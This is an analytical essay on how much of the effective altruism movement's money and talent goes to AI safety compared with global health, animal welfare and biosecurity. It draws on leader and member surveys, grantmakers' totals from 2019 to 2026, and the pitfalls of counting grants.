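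One change was in how the surveys treated movement building and research into priorities. These and related activities formed a separate category in 2020, with 23 percent, and in 2024, with about 16 percent. In 2023 the organisers asked about them in a separate question, so the six purposes had to account for the whole total. A course to recruit AI safety researchers could count as movement building in 2020 or 2024, but in 2023 it would naturally count as AI. Excluding this category from the 2020 and 2024 results makes the figures more comparable. AI's share becomes 36 percent instead of 28 in 2020, and 32 percent instead of 27 in 2024, compared with 47 percent in 2023. The rise from 2020 to 2023 shrinks from 19 points to 11, and the fall from 2023 to 2024 shrinks from 20 points to 15. Both would shrink further if AI benefited from more than its proportional share of this work.

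The switch to financial resources probably lowered AI's share too, because global health relies more on the movement's money than on its people. For example, a leader could want half of the movement's most committed members to work on AI and a quarter of its money to go there. In 2023 that leader might have given a figure between the two, but the 2024 question covered only money, so the answer would have been 25 percent.

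The number of options matters because people who divide 100 points tend to give something to every option. An even split would give AI 17 percent with six options and 8 percent with a dozen. The same tendency could affect the longtermist total, which fell from about 75 percent in 2023 to 45.2 percent in 2024 even though both questions asked about resources in general. Four of the six purposes in 2023 were longtermist, so an even split would have given them 67 percent. In 2024 "longtermist" was one of three main areas, so an even split would have given it 33 percent. The actual averages were 8 and 12 points above these baselines. Few respondents can have split their points evenly, but even a partial tendency to do so would exaggerate the fall.

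The Centre also invited a different mix of guests in 2024. It chose them with a particular focus on the movement's branding and funding, and invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising. Such people may see more value in a movement with several causes, or may know more donors who care about health and animals. Support for promoting AI safety above the movement's other ideas also fell, though the wording of that question had not changed. Moss and Sleegers suspected that the new guest list might explain this fall too.

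AI's share of the longtermist total changed little, from about 55 percent in 2019 to 56 percent in 2020, 63 percent in 2023 and 59 percent in 2024. The larger shift was between longtermist causes and everything else. That pattern fits a change in the mix of people invited or options offered better than a loss of confidence in AI work specifically, which would more likely have moved money towards biosecurity and other longtermist causes.

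Some leaders may still have changed their minds. For instance, governments had begun to set up AI safety institutes, which might have made the movement's own money seem less essential. The published averages don't show whether leaders changed their minds, because they don't follow the same people from year to year. Comparing 2019 with 2024 is more reliable, because organisers asked for percentages across similar lists of specific causes in both years. Moss and Sleegers found that AI's share was similar in the two years, while global health's rose from 10.9 to 16.2 percent and farm animal welfare's from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. The shares for research into priorities and most other causes fell. This comparison is still inexact, because only the 2019 question included labour.

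The swing also looks less dramatic when converted into the weights used earlier. If AI is one cause and everything else is another, with logarithmic returns, moving from 27 to 47 percent requires AI's relative weight to rise by a factor of about 2.4. Estimates of how much risk a dollar removes are uncertain by far more than that, so a modest, reasonable change in a leader's guesses could produce the whole difference.

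### What AI safety experts wanted

The organisers of the 2023 forum also surveyed people who worked on AI safety. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, report that 19 of 54 experts replied. The 54 worked at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and all were concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. The organisers asked them what share of the movement's talent and money should go to AI safety over the next one to two years, and told them to assume that the current share was 30 percent.

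Direct answers ranged from about 20 percent to about 100 percent and were spread widely in between. One respondent expected the right share to be more than 30 percent and thought 50 percent was reasonable. Another wanted at least half of the best movement-building talent to concentrate on AI. A third expected transformative AI very soon but was unsure how much money the field could use well, and could imagine the right share being anything from slightly less than the current one to everything. This respondent also noted that the world's other problems had not become less important.

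An expert who was "not very excited about our current marginal use of resources" suggested 25 percent, then wondered whether better uses of money might justify more than 30 percent. Two respondents thought AI already had a substantial portion of the movement's talent once quality was taken into account. Two others worried that going nearly "all in" would tie AI safety too closely to effective altruism's reputation.

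Some of these experts would have cut their own cause's share of the money, or hesitated to raise it. Their answers are more informative than the high ones, because people who have devoted their careers to a cause might be expected to want most of the money for it. They mainly doubted how much good the next dollar or recruit would do. But the sample was tiny, the Centre's staff already knew the people they asked, and nearly two-thirds of those people didn't reply.

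The experts' figures are also hard to compare with the leaders' 47 percent. The organisers mentioned 30 percent, which gave everyone a common starting point but may have pulled answers towards that figure. The shorter period also matters, because someone who wanted AI to receive 80 percent of each year's resources for two years and 30 percent for the next three would recommend an average of 50 percent over five years if total spending stayed the same each year.

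The experts disagreed about whether such a sprint made sense. About eight preferred to pace spending because they expected opportunities to remain good for five to ten years. About five thought the next one or two years were especially important for the field, and a similar number saw a brief opening for policy work in the next few months. Supporters of a sprint cited short timelines, upcoming political events and the likelihood of more resources later. Opponents expected the field to mature and more chances to influence policy to arise.

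### A later question about the margin

In February 2026 the Centre surveyed people attending its Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who allowed it to publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25 percent. The organisers asked whether people tackling existential risks should put more or less into each type of risk, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). They did not ask what AI's share of the whole movement should be.

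Respondents most strongly supported work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. It scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. Work on preventing misaligned AI from taking over scored −0.14. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more of that work, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Since both are AI risks, the negative score does not mean that respondents wanted AI to get a smaller share.

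A critic in the comments objected that the question was ambiguous, because respondents who imagined new money could vote to expand everything, while those who imagined a fixed budget had to cut something. The critic also thought the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them influential memos about human takeovers to read. An organiser agreed that the memos had an effect but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them.

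Respondents could also choose up to three kinds of work that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The leading choices were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. In memos written for the meeting, attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was limiting AI safety more than a lack of money. Someone who believes this could consider AI the most important cause and still see little point in raising its share of donations until there are more people to hire.

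## What ordinary members recommended

In the winter of 2023–24, Rethink Priorities asked ordinary members to divide the movement's resources among causes. On average, they gave 23 percent to AI, about half of what leaders had recommended in August 2023, and almost 30 percent to global health. AI compares better with global health when members rate each cause separately. In the EA Survey, a recurring survey of people who identify with effective altruism, AI was rated well below global health in 2015 but about equal to it by 2024.

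### How the survey works

Anyone can take the EA Survey. Volunteers at Rethink Charity ran the early editions, and Rethink Priorities later took over. They have publicised it through online forums, social media, local groups and organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. About 3,000 people rated causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024.

Nobody knows how well these respondents represent the movement. American pollsters can weight a sample to match the census, but effective altruism has no equivalent. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* adds that many members don't respond, that response rates probably differ between groups, and that the membership is hard to find and keeps changing. The results could therefore depend on where the organisers advertise. In *EA Survey 2019 Series*, Dullaghan (2020) found that the odds of calling AI the top priority were about 2.5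 times as high for members of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI, as for other respondents. A survey that recruited heavily on LessWrong would therefore find more support for AI.

Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority, so they don't have to make trade-offs. In 2024 at least half of respondents thought that every cause on the list deserved significant resources. Two people who both call AI the top priority and global health a near-top one might still want to split the money differently, one 90 to 10 and the other 55 to 45. To find out what respondents would give up to fund AI, a survey would have to ask them to divide a fixed total.

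### AI's rise in the ratings

In the surveys of 2014 and 2015, about 16 percent of respondents thought AI should get no resources. By 2017 only 6 percent did, according to McCormick (2017) in *Cause Area Preferences*. Global poverty, the survey's name for global health at the time, was still the top priority for 41 percent of respondents, compared with 16 percent for AI. In 2019 AI came third in top-priority votes, behind climate change. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, global poverty still had the highest average rating, with AI and research into priorities roughly level in second place.

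By 2022 members rated global poverty, AI and biosecurity about equally. In 2024 around 70 percent rated AI as a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health that highly. AI was a top priority for 35 percent and global health for 30 percent. The share giving AI top priority had more than doubled since 2017, while the share for global health had fallen by about a quarter. The comparison with 2017 is rough because the list of causes had changed and respondents could give several causes the top rating.

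An average can rise because people change their minds or because different people answer. Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time?*, matched 184 people who took the survey in both 2015 and 2017. Of these, 36 raised AI to a top or near-top priority and only 7 demoted it, while 9 promoted global poverty and 17 demoted it. Many people therefore did change their minds, although the sample included only those who stayed interested enough to answer twice.

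People's own accounts fit this pattern. In 2019, 42 percent of respondents told Dullaghan that they had changed cause since joining. Most of these people had started with global poverty, and just over half had moved to the long-term future. When respondents could pick only one broad cause, 55 percent of those who chose the long-term future had switched causes, compared with 16 percent of those who chose global poverty.

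Global poverty came first when respondents rated a long list of causes, where separate entries for AI, biosecurity and nuclear war divided the longtermist vote. When respondents had to choose one of five broad areas, 41 percent picked the long-term future and catastrophic risks. Treating that figure as support for AI would overstate it, because many of these respondents were not choosing AI. Of the people who had called climate change a top priority, 46 percent also chose the long-term future.

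Between 2022 and 2024, only AI and animal welfare gained in the ratings. Agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale over the same period, so growing concern for distant generations can't explain AI's latest gains. Rapid progress in AI seems a likelier cause, though the researchers didn't ask people why their ratings had changed.

### Dividing a budget

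Rethink Priorities first asked members for percentages in a supplementary survey that ran from December 2023 to January 2024. About 600 people took part, though many skipped some questions. Jamie E and Moss report these averages:

| Cause | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farm animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
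| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

The order depends on how one groups the causes. Existential risks together received 39.2 percent, more than global health, while farm and wild animals together received 23.8 percent, slightly more than AI. The medians were close to the averages, so a few extreme answers don't explain the result. The researchers estimate that about half of respondents gave global health their largest share, or tied it for largest, and that 37 percent did the same for AI.

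These percentages may describe members' ideal allocation more than a plan for reaching it. Jamie E and Moss point out that respondents may not have considered practical problems such as the effects of moving money quickly. A member who wants AI to get 23 percent eventually might still oppose doubling its budget next year.

The 2024 EA Survey asked a larger sample a budget question, but only about broad areas. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* gives the averages as 35.0 percent for longtermist causes, 36.6 percent for near-term work on people, 24.3 percent for near-term work on animals and 10.0 percent for everything else. These add up to 105.9 percent because, according to a footnote in the full report, the researchers averaged each category over only the people who filled it in.

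For example, everyone may have filled in the three main categories, while many left "other" blank because they wanted to give it nothing. Leaving those people out would make the average for "other" too high. Counting each blank as zero would lower it to about 4 percent and leave the main figures unchanged. If the blanks were spread more widely, shrinking every figure in proportion would put longtermist causes at 33 percent, so their share is about a third under both assumptions.

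AI's share of the 35 percent for longtermist causes is unknown. In the earlier survey, AI got 59 percent of what members allocated to existential risks. The same proportion here would give AI about 21 percent of all resources, but this is a rough guess because AI's ratings had risen by 2024 and "longtermist" can include work unrelated to existential risk.

One reader asked whether AI belonged in the longtermist category, since many members fear a catastrophe within ten years. Respondents who thought this way could have put money for AI under near-term work on people, but most of them probably didn't. Respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as those who rated it low, and less to near-term ones.

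### How engagement changes the answers

Members who called themselves highly engaged allocated 38.9 percent to longtermist causes in 2024, compared with 29.7 percent among less engaged members. The difference was larger for near-term work to help people, to which the highly engaged allocated 29.6 percent and the less engaged 45.8 percent. Engagement predicted answers far better than age, gender or student status did.

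The survey probably underrepresents less engaged members, who have less reason to answer it. But this can't greatly distort the longtermist figure, because any mix of less engaged and highly engaged members gives an average between about 30 and 39 percent. If only a fifth of the movement were highly engaged, the average would be 31.5 percent.

Highly engaged and less engaged members appear further apart in how they rated causes than in how they would divide a budget. In 2022, 47 percent of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, and 13 percent gave it only to near-term ones. Among less engaged respondents, 26 percent gave it only to longtermist causes and 31 percent only to near-term ones. But when asked about budgets in 2023, both groups put global health first and AI second. Highly engaged members gave more to AI and farm animals and less to global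 health than less engaged members did, but Jamie E and Moss found no dramatic difference.

The measure of engagement is also biased towards people who take part in the movement's organisations and events. The survey's definition of the highest level mentions leading a local group or working at an organisation in the movement, and the next level mentions conferences and career coaching. A doctor who gives away a third of her salary but doesn't attend conferences might not qualify for either. In a comment under the 2022 results, Grayden objected that people interested in global health often give money or work outside the movement, and so count as less engaged even if they are just as committed. The 2024 survey gives some support to this, since effective giving was the main way of doing good for 38 percent of less engaged respondents and only 17 percent of highly engaged ones.

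David Moss agreed that engagement differs from commitment, but found the same pattern with other measures. Even people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge to donate favored longtermist causes more than other respondents did, so the definition of engagement can't explain the whole difference.

Another reader, Devon Fritz, thought the surveys overstated independent support for longtermism because most money for building the movement had gone to longtermist work. If a funder pays for student groups and courses that promote a cause, the people who go through them can be expected to favor it. Moss accepted that money had some influence, but guessed that endorsements from respected people and organizations had persuaded many members independently of the funding.

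### Whose views should count

Organisations use these surveys to justify their priorities. Todd (2020), for example, used the 2019 survey to defend the leaders' percentages. About 450 of its 2,100 respondents put themselves at the highest level of engagement. Todd guessed that 40 percent of such people had taken the survey, which implied a core of around 1,000. Of the highly engaged respondents, 48 percent named a longtermist cause as the most important, 28 percent named movement building or research into priorities, and 24 percent named a near-term cause. Leaders would have given these areas 54, 20 and 24 percent of resources, respectively.

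The match was weaker among members outside the core. When members at the second-highest level of engagement were included, the share for longtermist causes fell to 43 percent and the share for near-term causes rose to 33 percent. Among moderately engaged members, global poverty and climate change were the most popular causes. Todd still thought it reasonable to design conferences and similar services around the core.

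He acknowledged that his comparison mixes two measures, how leaders would divide a budget and which cause members favour most. If all 100 members of a group consider AI the best cause but each would give it 40 percent of the money, a count of favourite causes puts AI at 100 percent. Agreement between leaders' budgets and members' favourites could therefore be partly a coincidence.

The critics cared more about how the agreement had come about. Denise Melchin expected people who weren't longtermists to report less engagement or stop identifying with the movement, even if their donations and careers stayed the same. She also doubted that every apparent convert to longtermism had been persuaded. She might have looked like one, but she described herself as fairly agnostic and said she had put the community's preferences ahead of her own. Michael Plant argued that if leaders were supposed to represent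 members, reaching agreement by having the dissenters leave was no success. He suggested inviting a wider range of people to the leaders' meetings.

Jonas Vollmer replied that he knew many more people who had become longtermists than people who had left over longtermism. The matched surveys support the first part of his claim, since they show individuals moving towards AI, but they can't show how many people left, because people who lose interest in the movement rarely fill in its survey. Moss found that the views of people active on the movement's online forum had been fairly stable since 2017, but his data would not capture any earlier departures.

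The 2023–24 survey contains indirect evidence that the causes the movement emphasizes affect who joins. Rethink Priorities asked respondents whether they would still have become involved if the movement had not done significant work on the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority said they probably would have, but almost a third said they probably would not. If the movement neglected global health, some people who favor that cause would presumably never join, so its surveys would not count them.

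### Dissatisfaction with the emphasis on AI

That winter Rethink Priorities also asked members how satisfied they were with the community. The average among 398 respondents was 6.77 out of 10, down from 6.99 shortly after the FTX collapse a year earlier. Of the 304 who chose to explain any dissatisfaction, 16 percent said that too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism was a very important reason for it. That is about 49 people, or one in eight of all respondents.

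A broader complaint about how the movement chooses its causes was a very important reason for 22 percent. Most of these answers also mentioned AI or longtermism, and the rest mainly asked for more attention to animals and global health. Members had other grievances besides the emphasis on AI, including leadership (20 percent), diversity and inclusion (19 percent), and scandals (18 percent).

These figures are a poor guide to how many members think AI gets too much. The question asked only for reasons to be unhappy, and people had to bring up AI themselves, so some who agreed with the complaint may not have mentioned it. The most dissatisfied members had probably left, and there was no comparable question for people who wanted more money to go to AI.

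### What members fund

Donations show what people do when the money is their own. Rethink Priorities added up the gifts that respondents to the 2020 survey had reported to charities in each cause:

| Cause | Respondents who gave to it | Total reported | Share of the four totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | 62% | $1,703,870 | 55% |
| Animals | 27% | $645,086 | 21% |
| Long-term future and AI | 18% | $418,403 | 14% |
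| Movement building | 17% | $330,910 | 11% |

The long-term future, including AI, got about a seventh of this money, although 41 percent of respondents had chosen it as their top broad cause a year earlier. Several things could explain the difference. Members who think AI is the most important problem may work on it and give to bednets, or may give elsewhere because they expect large funders to cover the best AI projects. People who mainly give also tend to be less engaged, and less engaged members favor global health. Dollar totals also give large donors far more weight than small ones, so they can differ from what most members prefer.

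After 2020, the organisers shortened the survey by dropping questions about gifts to individual charities. The survey therefore can't show whether members' own giving shifted towards AI, as their ratings did, after ChatGPT appeared.

More recent evidence comes from a small yearly vote in which users of the movement's forum pay into a shared fund and rank the charities that should receive it. Tremlett (2025) reports in *Donation Election 2025 Winners* that 314 people voted in 2025, and that the money went to the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation. The 2024 winners were the same two animal groups and Rethink Priorities, which does research on several causes.

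No organisation devoted to AI won in either year, but an AI group with a budget of millions had little reason to enter. The three 2025 winners shared about $15,000, and under the rules in the EA Forum's *Donation Election (2025)*, a charity could compete only if it had posted during a particular week in November about how it would use extra money.

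## Where the money went

Members' own gifts are a small part of the movement's spending, so AI's share depends mostly on a few large funders. Todd estimated that in 2019 the movement was spending about $416 million a year, with $40 million (10 percent) going to AI. But leaders surveyed that year wanted AI to get about 30 percent of resources.

| Cause, 2019 | Money | Share of money | Most engaged people working on it | Share of people |
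|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $185 million | 44% | 133 | 6% |
| Animal welfare | $55 million | 13% | 221 | 9% |
| Biosecurity | $41 million | 10% | 96 | 4% |
| AI | $40 million | 10% | 430 | 18% |
| Movement building, rationality and research into priorities | $26 million | 6% | 885 | 38% |
| Everything else | $69 million | 17% | 592 | 25% |

Biosecurity received slightly more than AI, and other catastrophic risks received another $11 million. Treating the total for catastrophic risks as AI funding would therefore more than double the actual figure for AI.

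Todd averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, because it often paid for three or more years of work at once. The average was about $260 million a year. He added $80 million that other donors had given to GiveWell's recommended charities, and $20 million for gifts that GiveWell thought it had influenced but had not counted. The least certain number for AI is the $30 million he guessed for all other donors to longtermist causes and movement building, based on the medium-sized donors he knew about. Even if they gave twice that much and all the extra money went to AI, AI's share would have been only 16 percent.

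### Adding the value of labour

AI's share of the people was nearly twice its share of the money. To combine the two, Todd guessed that a year of one person's work was worth $100,000. At that rate, the 430 people working on AI add $43 million to its $40 million in funding, for a total of $83 million, or 13 percent of the combined $652 million. He warned that the $100,000 figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. One reader argued for about $400,000, because some people doing direct work could probably have earned and donated millions of dollars a year instead.

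| Value of a year's work | AI | Global health | Movement building, rationality and research into priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 10% | 44% | 6% |
| $100,000 | 13% | 30% | 18% |
| $400,000 | 16% | 18% | 28% |
| $1 million | 17% | 11% | 33% |

AI's share in 2019 was below the recommended share whatever value we guess for labour, because counting labour can't raise it above 18 percent, AI's share of the people. The guess matters more for global health, which looks heavily overfunded by leaders' standards if labour is given a low value and only somewhat overfunded if it is given a high one.

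The headcount is also uncertain. Todd took it from a survey in which people could name several causes, and many of those who named movement building were volunteers who ran local groups part-time. A reader suggested counting only half of that group, which raises AI's share from 16 to 18 percent if a year's work is valued at $400,000.

The share of effective altruists working on AI has probably grown since 2019. *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, a post from January 2026, includes figures from the 2024 EA Survey on respondents who worked for one of the movement's organisations or did other direct work. AI made up 27 percent of the causes they named, compared with 12 percent each for global health and animal welfare. The 2019 figures covered the most engaged members, so the two surveys are only roughly comparable.

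### Spending since 2019

Effective altruism has no official accounts, so volunteers have compiled spending figures from public grant lists. The two largest grantmakers, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, have published better figures for recent years. The table uses Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, its separate figures for biosecurity, and GiveWell's grants from all donors.

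| Year | Coefficient Giving, AI | Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | Coefficient Giving, all causes | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | About $650 million | $397 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | Over $1 billion | $418 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million for part of the year | Not published | Close to or above $1 billion expected |

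The $650 million figure is inferred from Coefficient Giving's statement that its total grew by over 50 percent in 2025. On these figures, AI's share of its giving rose from about 26 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025. AI received more than five times as much as biosecurity in both years, whereas Todd found the two roughly equal in 2019. AI's share has therefore grown both within catastrophic-risk funding and across the movement as a whole.

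Even for one funder in one year, the estimate depends on which grants count as AI. Manifund, which runs a charitable funding platform, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety donations at $409 million instead of $351 million, which would make AI's share 41 percent. Another version of the same list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, explains that its figure comes from public grants by two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across catastrophic risks. The figure may include grants from the second fund that have little to do with AI, but it leaves out any unpublished AI grants.

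Figures for the years before 2024 are less reliable. Longterm Wiki, which collects claims about the field, quotes an estimate that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. The 2024 figure of $168 million is nearly four times that, but much of the increase may come from a wider definition that includes security and fieldbuilding, since Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants alone were also $46 million in 2024. Those grants more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million.

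Estimating AI's share of the whole movement's giving in 2025 requires combining several sources. In the data behind *EA is underfunding animal advocacy*, Coefficient Giving accounts for about two-thirds of the money, which implies a total of about $1.5 billion. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI and the $157 million that Manifund lists for AI safety from other funders add up to $508 million, or about a third of the total. That is more than three times AI's share in 2019 and somewhat above the 27 percent of money that leaders recommended in 2024. It is also above AI's share of the people in the 2024 survey, whereas in 2019 AI's share of the money was below its share of the people.

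A commenter on that post concluded the opposite, that AI, like animal welfare, was getting less than the surveys favoured. The post appeared before Coefficient Giving published its 2025 totals, which may explain the difference. If some of the money the leaders wanted for movement building counts as AI funding, AI's share exceeds the 27 percent they favoured by less, or not at all.

AI has received far more money in 2026, but its share has probably changed much less. Coefficient Giving has also allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. Together with $150 million for biosecurity and $1 billion for AI, that makes $2.15 billion, so AI's share would be at most 47 percent. If GiveWell's recommendations received about $100 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025, as planned, roughly $480 million went to everything else. If that amount stayed the same in 2026, AI's share would be about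 38 percent, only 3 points higher than in 2025, despite nearly three times as much funding. The share could be lower still, because Coefficient Giving is also expanding that other work.

### A funder that gives mostly to AI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34 million round in 2025, or 86 percent, to AI. Biosecurity received $2.6 million, and most of the rest went to a mix of causes that included fertility, longevity and forecasting. Some recipients do several kinds of work, so AI's share could be anywhere from 82 to 89 percent. The fund seems to have spread its money more widely in earlier years, giving more to work on nuclear risk and on helping societies survive any kind of global catastrophe. Some of its earlier grantees have since moved into AI.

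This fund gives almost nothing to causes other than AI, but it is small. Adding its 2025 round to Coefficient Giving's total raises AI's combined share only from 35 to 37 percent.

Other AI funders are growing quickly, however. Manifund expects 13 funders to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share would fall from 72 to 54 percent. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, which is expected to give $250 million. It is debatable whether its grants count as effective altruist giving, and including them would raise AI's share of that giving even if the movement's older donors kept the same priorities.

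### Why grant records mislead

Late reporting has already caused one false alarm that AI and other longtermist work were squeezing out global health. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a volunteer's update of an earlier tally, estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants at about $195 million by doubling the total in GiveWell's database for the first half of the year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) later reported $418 million, more than twice as much. The volunteer withdrew some of the post's conclusions after readers supplied better data. One reader had also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, which would make that total too low as well.

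EA Funds' public database was also incomplete. In December 2023 it showed $4.8 million in global health grants for 2022 and none for 2023, but those figures later rose to about $11 million and $3.4 million. The *EA Grants Database*, a website launched in February 2026, is easier to update because a script collects funders' lists. But it covers only funders that publish their figures, and an early user found that it had no Coefficient Giving grants after September 2025, which its creator then fixed.

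AI grants can be missed in downloaded data because of how they are labelled. *Historical EA funding data*, the 2022 tally that the later post updated, used an export from Open Philanthropy that kept only one label per grant, so some AI grants, including one of more than $13 million, appeared only as "Longtermism". A reader concluded that FTX's philanthropic fund had given AI $20 million in 2022 and Open Philanthropy only $1.8 million. Including that one grant would have raised Open Philanthropy's figure to about $15 million. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* avoids this mistake by giving many grants several labels, but anyone who adds up the totals for each label will count those grants more than once.

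AI's share also depends on which grants are counted in the total. The 2022 version of *Historical EA funding data* left about 20 percent of Open Philanthropy's money out of its summary because that money had gone to areas such as criminal justice reform. Longterm Wiki quotes an estimate that between 2017 and 2024 AI safety received $336 million of Open Philanthropy's $2.8 billion, or 12 percent. Leaving out a fifth of the $2.8 billion would raise that share to 15 percent.

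Money that passes through several organisations is easy to count twice. Open Philanthropy has funded GiveWell's recommendations and EA Funds, and all three list the resulting grants. Excluding every GiveWell grant that included Open Philanthropy money would remove too much, since other donors often paid for part of the same grant. The risk of double counting is unusually large in 2026, because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and GiveWell's own expected $1 billion in grants are largely the same money. Adding them would make global health look almost twice as well funded as it is.

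Yearly totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety lab Redwood Research. Counting commitments puts the full $138 million in 2026, while spreading each grant evenly over its term gives about $58 million a year. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving for October 2026, about a third of the $68 million, so one database can record the same award at three times the size another does. In 2022, multi-year grants had the reverse effect on animal welfare, whose share of that year's grants looked likely to fall to about 5 percent, partly because the largest groups had received two- or three-year grants in 2021.

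Nobody has settled which donors to count in the total for effective altruist giving. Todd excluded the Gates Foundation and others who did not give as part of the movement. Including just $1 billion of their giving to causes other than AI would have lowered AI's share in 2019 from 10 percent to 3 percent. Between 2023 and 2024, the movement's funding rose if analysts counted Founders Pledge, the Navigation Fund and other funders missing from the main databases, but seemed to fall if they did not.

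Some resources never appear as grants. Good Ventures lists its investments separately, so a count of its grants misses any investment meant to do good. AI companies also pay their own safety staff, and Coefficient Giving says some of them could earn millions of dollars a year. A hundred people at $1 million each would cost more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025. Those salaries are not donations, but like other outside money, they affect what the next donated dollar can achieve.

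Manifund's *Trace*, a database of donations, is broader than the older tallies because it includes guesses for funders that do not report. It is less reliable for calculating a cause's exact share of giving, both because of those guesses and because AI software assigns most of its cause labels.

### Did the money move from bednets to AI?

AI's share of effective altruist giving grew from about 10 percent in 2019 to about a third in 2025. Critics often say that the movement used to buy bednets and now spends its money on AI, but it is much less clear that global health's share has fallen. In 2025, GiveWell's grants alone equalled about 28 percent of the estimated $1.5 billion total. Coefficient Giving also funds health work, but its published figures do not show that spending separately. If everything it spent outside AI, biosecurity and farm animals counted as global health, global health's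 share would have been about 54 percent. The 2019 share was 44 percent, well within the range of 28 to 54 percent.

Todd counted $185 million for all of global health in 2019, and GiveWell's grants alone came to $418 million in 2025. AI funding grew much faster, from $40 million to roughly $500 million, but most of the new AI money could not have come from global health, because spending there more than doubled.

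The critics have a better case over a shorter period. GiveWell raised $293 million in 2020 and $595 million in 2021, according to a GiveWell passage quoted by a reader in *Historical EA funding data*. In 2024 it raised $415 million, according to GiveWell, 30 percent less than at the peak. Much of the decline came from one donor, Open Philanthropy, which had announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021 and tentatively planned $500 million a year for 2022 and 2023, but later scaled back to about $100 million a year.

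AI can't have absorbed all of that reduction. Open Philanthropy's AI total in 2024 was $168 million, less than the $200 million fall in its support for GiveWell after 2021. Some of the money probably did move in the sense that matters to the critics, because Open Philanthropy had decided to favour catastrophic risks with its extra money while cutting support for GiveWell's charities. Grant records show both changes, but not what the bednet budget would have been if nobody had worried about AI.

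Public records also show little sign of a general move out of health between 2022 and 2024. A commenter on the 2025 update of *Historical EA funding data* calculated that, after inflation, global health grants fell by 9 percent, longtermist grants by 13 percent and animal welfare grants by 23 percent. Catastrophic-risk grants missing from the data could explain why longtermist grants appear to have fallen more than health grants. The volunteer who made the update found that Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending on AI was higher than in earlier years and its spending on other risks was about the same, so AI's growth does not seem to have come at the expense of biosecurity.

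The simple version of the critics' claim does not hold for 2026, when Coefficient Giving allocated $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving had first planned to give $175 million. To spend the larger amount, it halved the funding bar for its health and wellbeing work. A grant can now qualify if it saves a year of healthy life for $100, up from the equivalent of $50. The money buys bednets, among other things, and recent grants also paid for vaccination teams in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and for adding iron to wheat flour in India.

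The prospect of transformative AI was one reason Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures had for spending more on health. They expect that such AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later, which strengthens the case for spending a fixed health budget sooner. Their main reason for spending more was that they expected other donors to bring in much more money in the coming years.

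Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase a one-off surge, so AI's share could soon jump even if AI funding doesn't grow. Suppose Coefficient Giving's 2026 total is about $2.63 billion, as estimated above, and its support for GiveWell's recommendations then drops back to $175 million while everything else stays the same. AI's share would rise from 38 to 55 percent.

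## How gains and losses of wealth moved the share

Gains and losses in donors' wealth can also change AI's share without anyone changing their mind about AI. The wealth behind the movement has risen and fallen by tens of billions of dollars since 2021, and each swing changed how much the causes received, how good a grant had to be to get funded, or both.

### The FTX Future Fund

In mid-2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had a paper fortune of about $24 billion and intended to give most of it away. The FTX Future Fund, which he and his colleagues financed, had opened that February. It planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Its interests included safe AI, biosecurity and better institutions.

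By mid-June the fund had made grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI received $20 million of this, or 15 percent, less than biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes ($30 million) or effective altruism itself ($34 million). The fund had given more than 100 outsiders their own budgets, and they put 35 percent of their spending into AI. The fund's staff, who made much larger grants, put 7 percent of theirs into AI.

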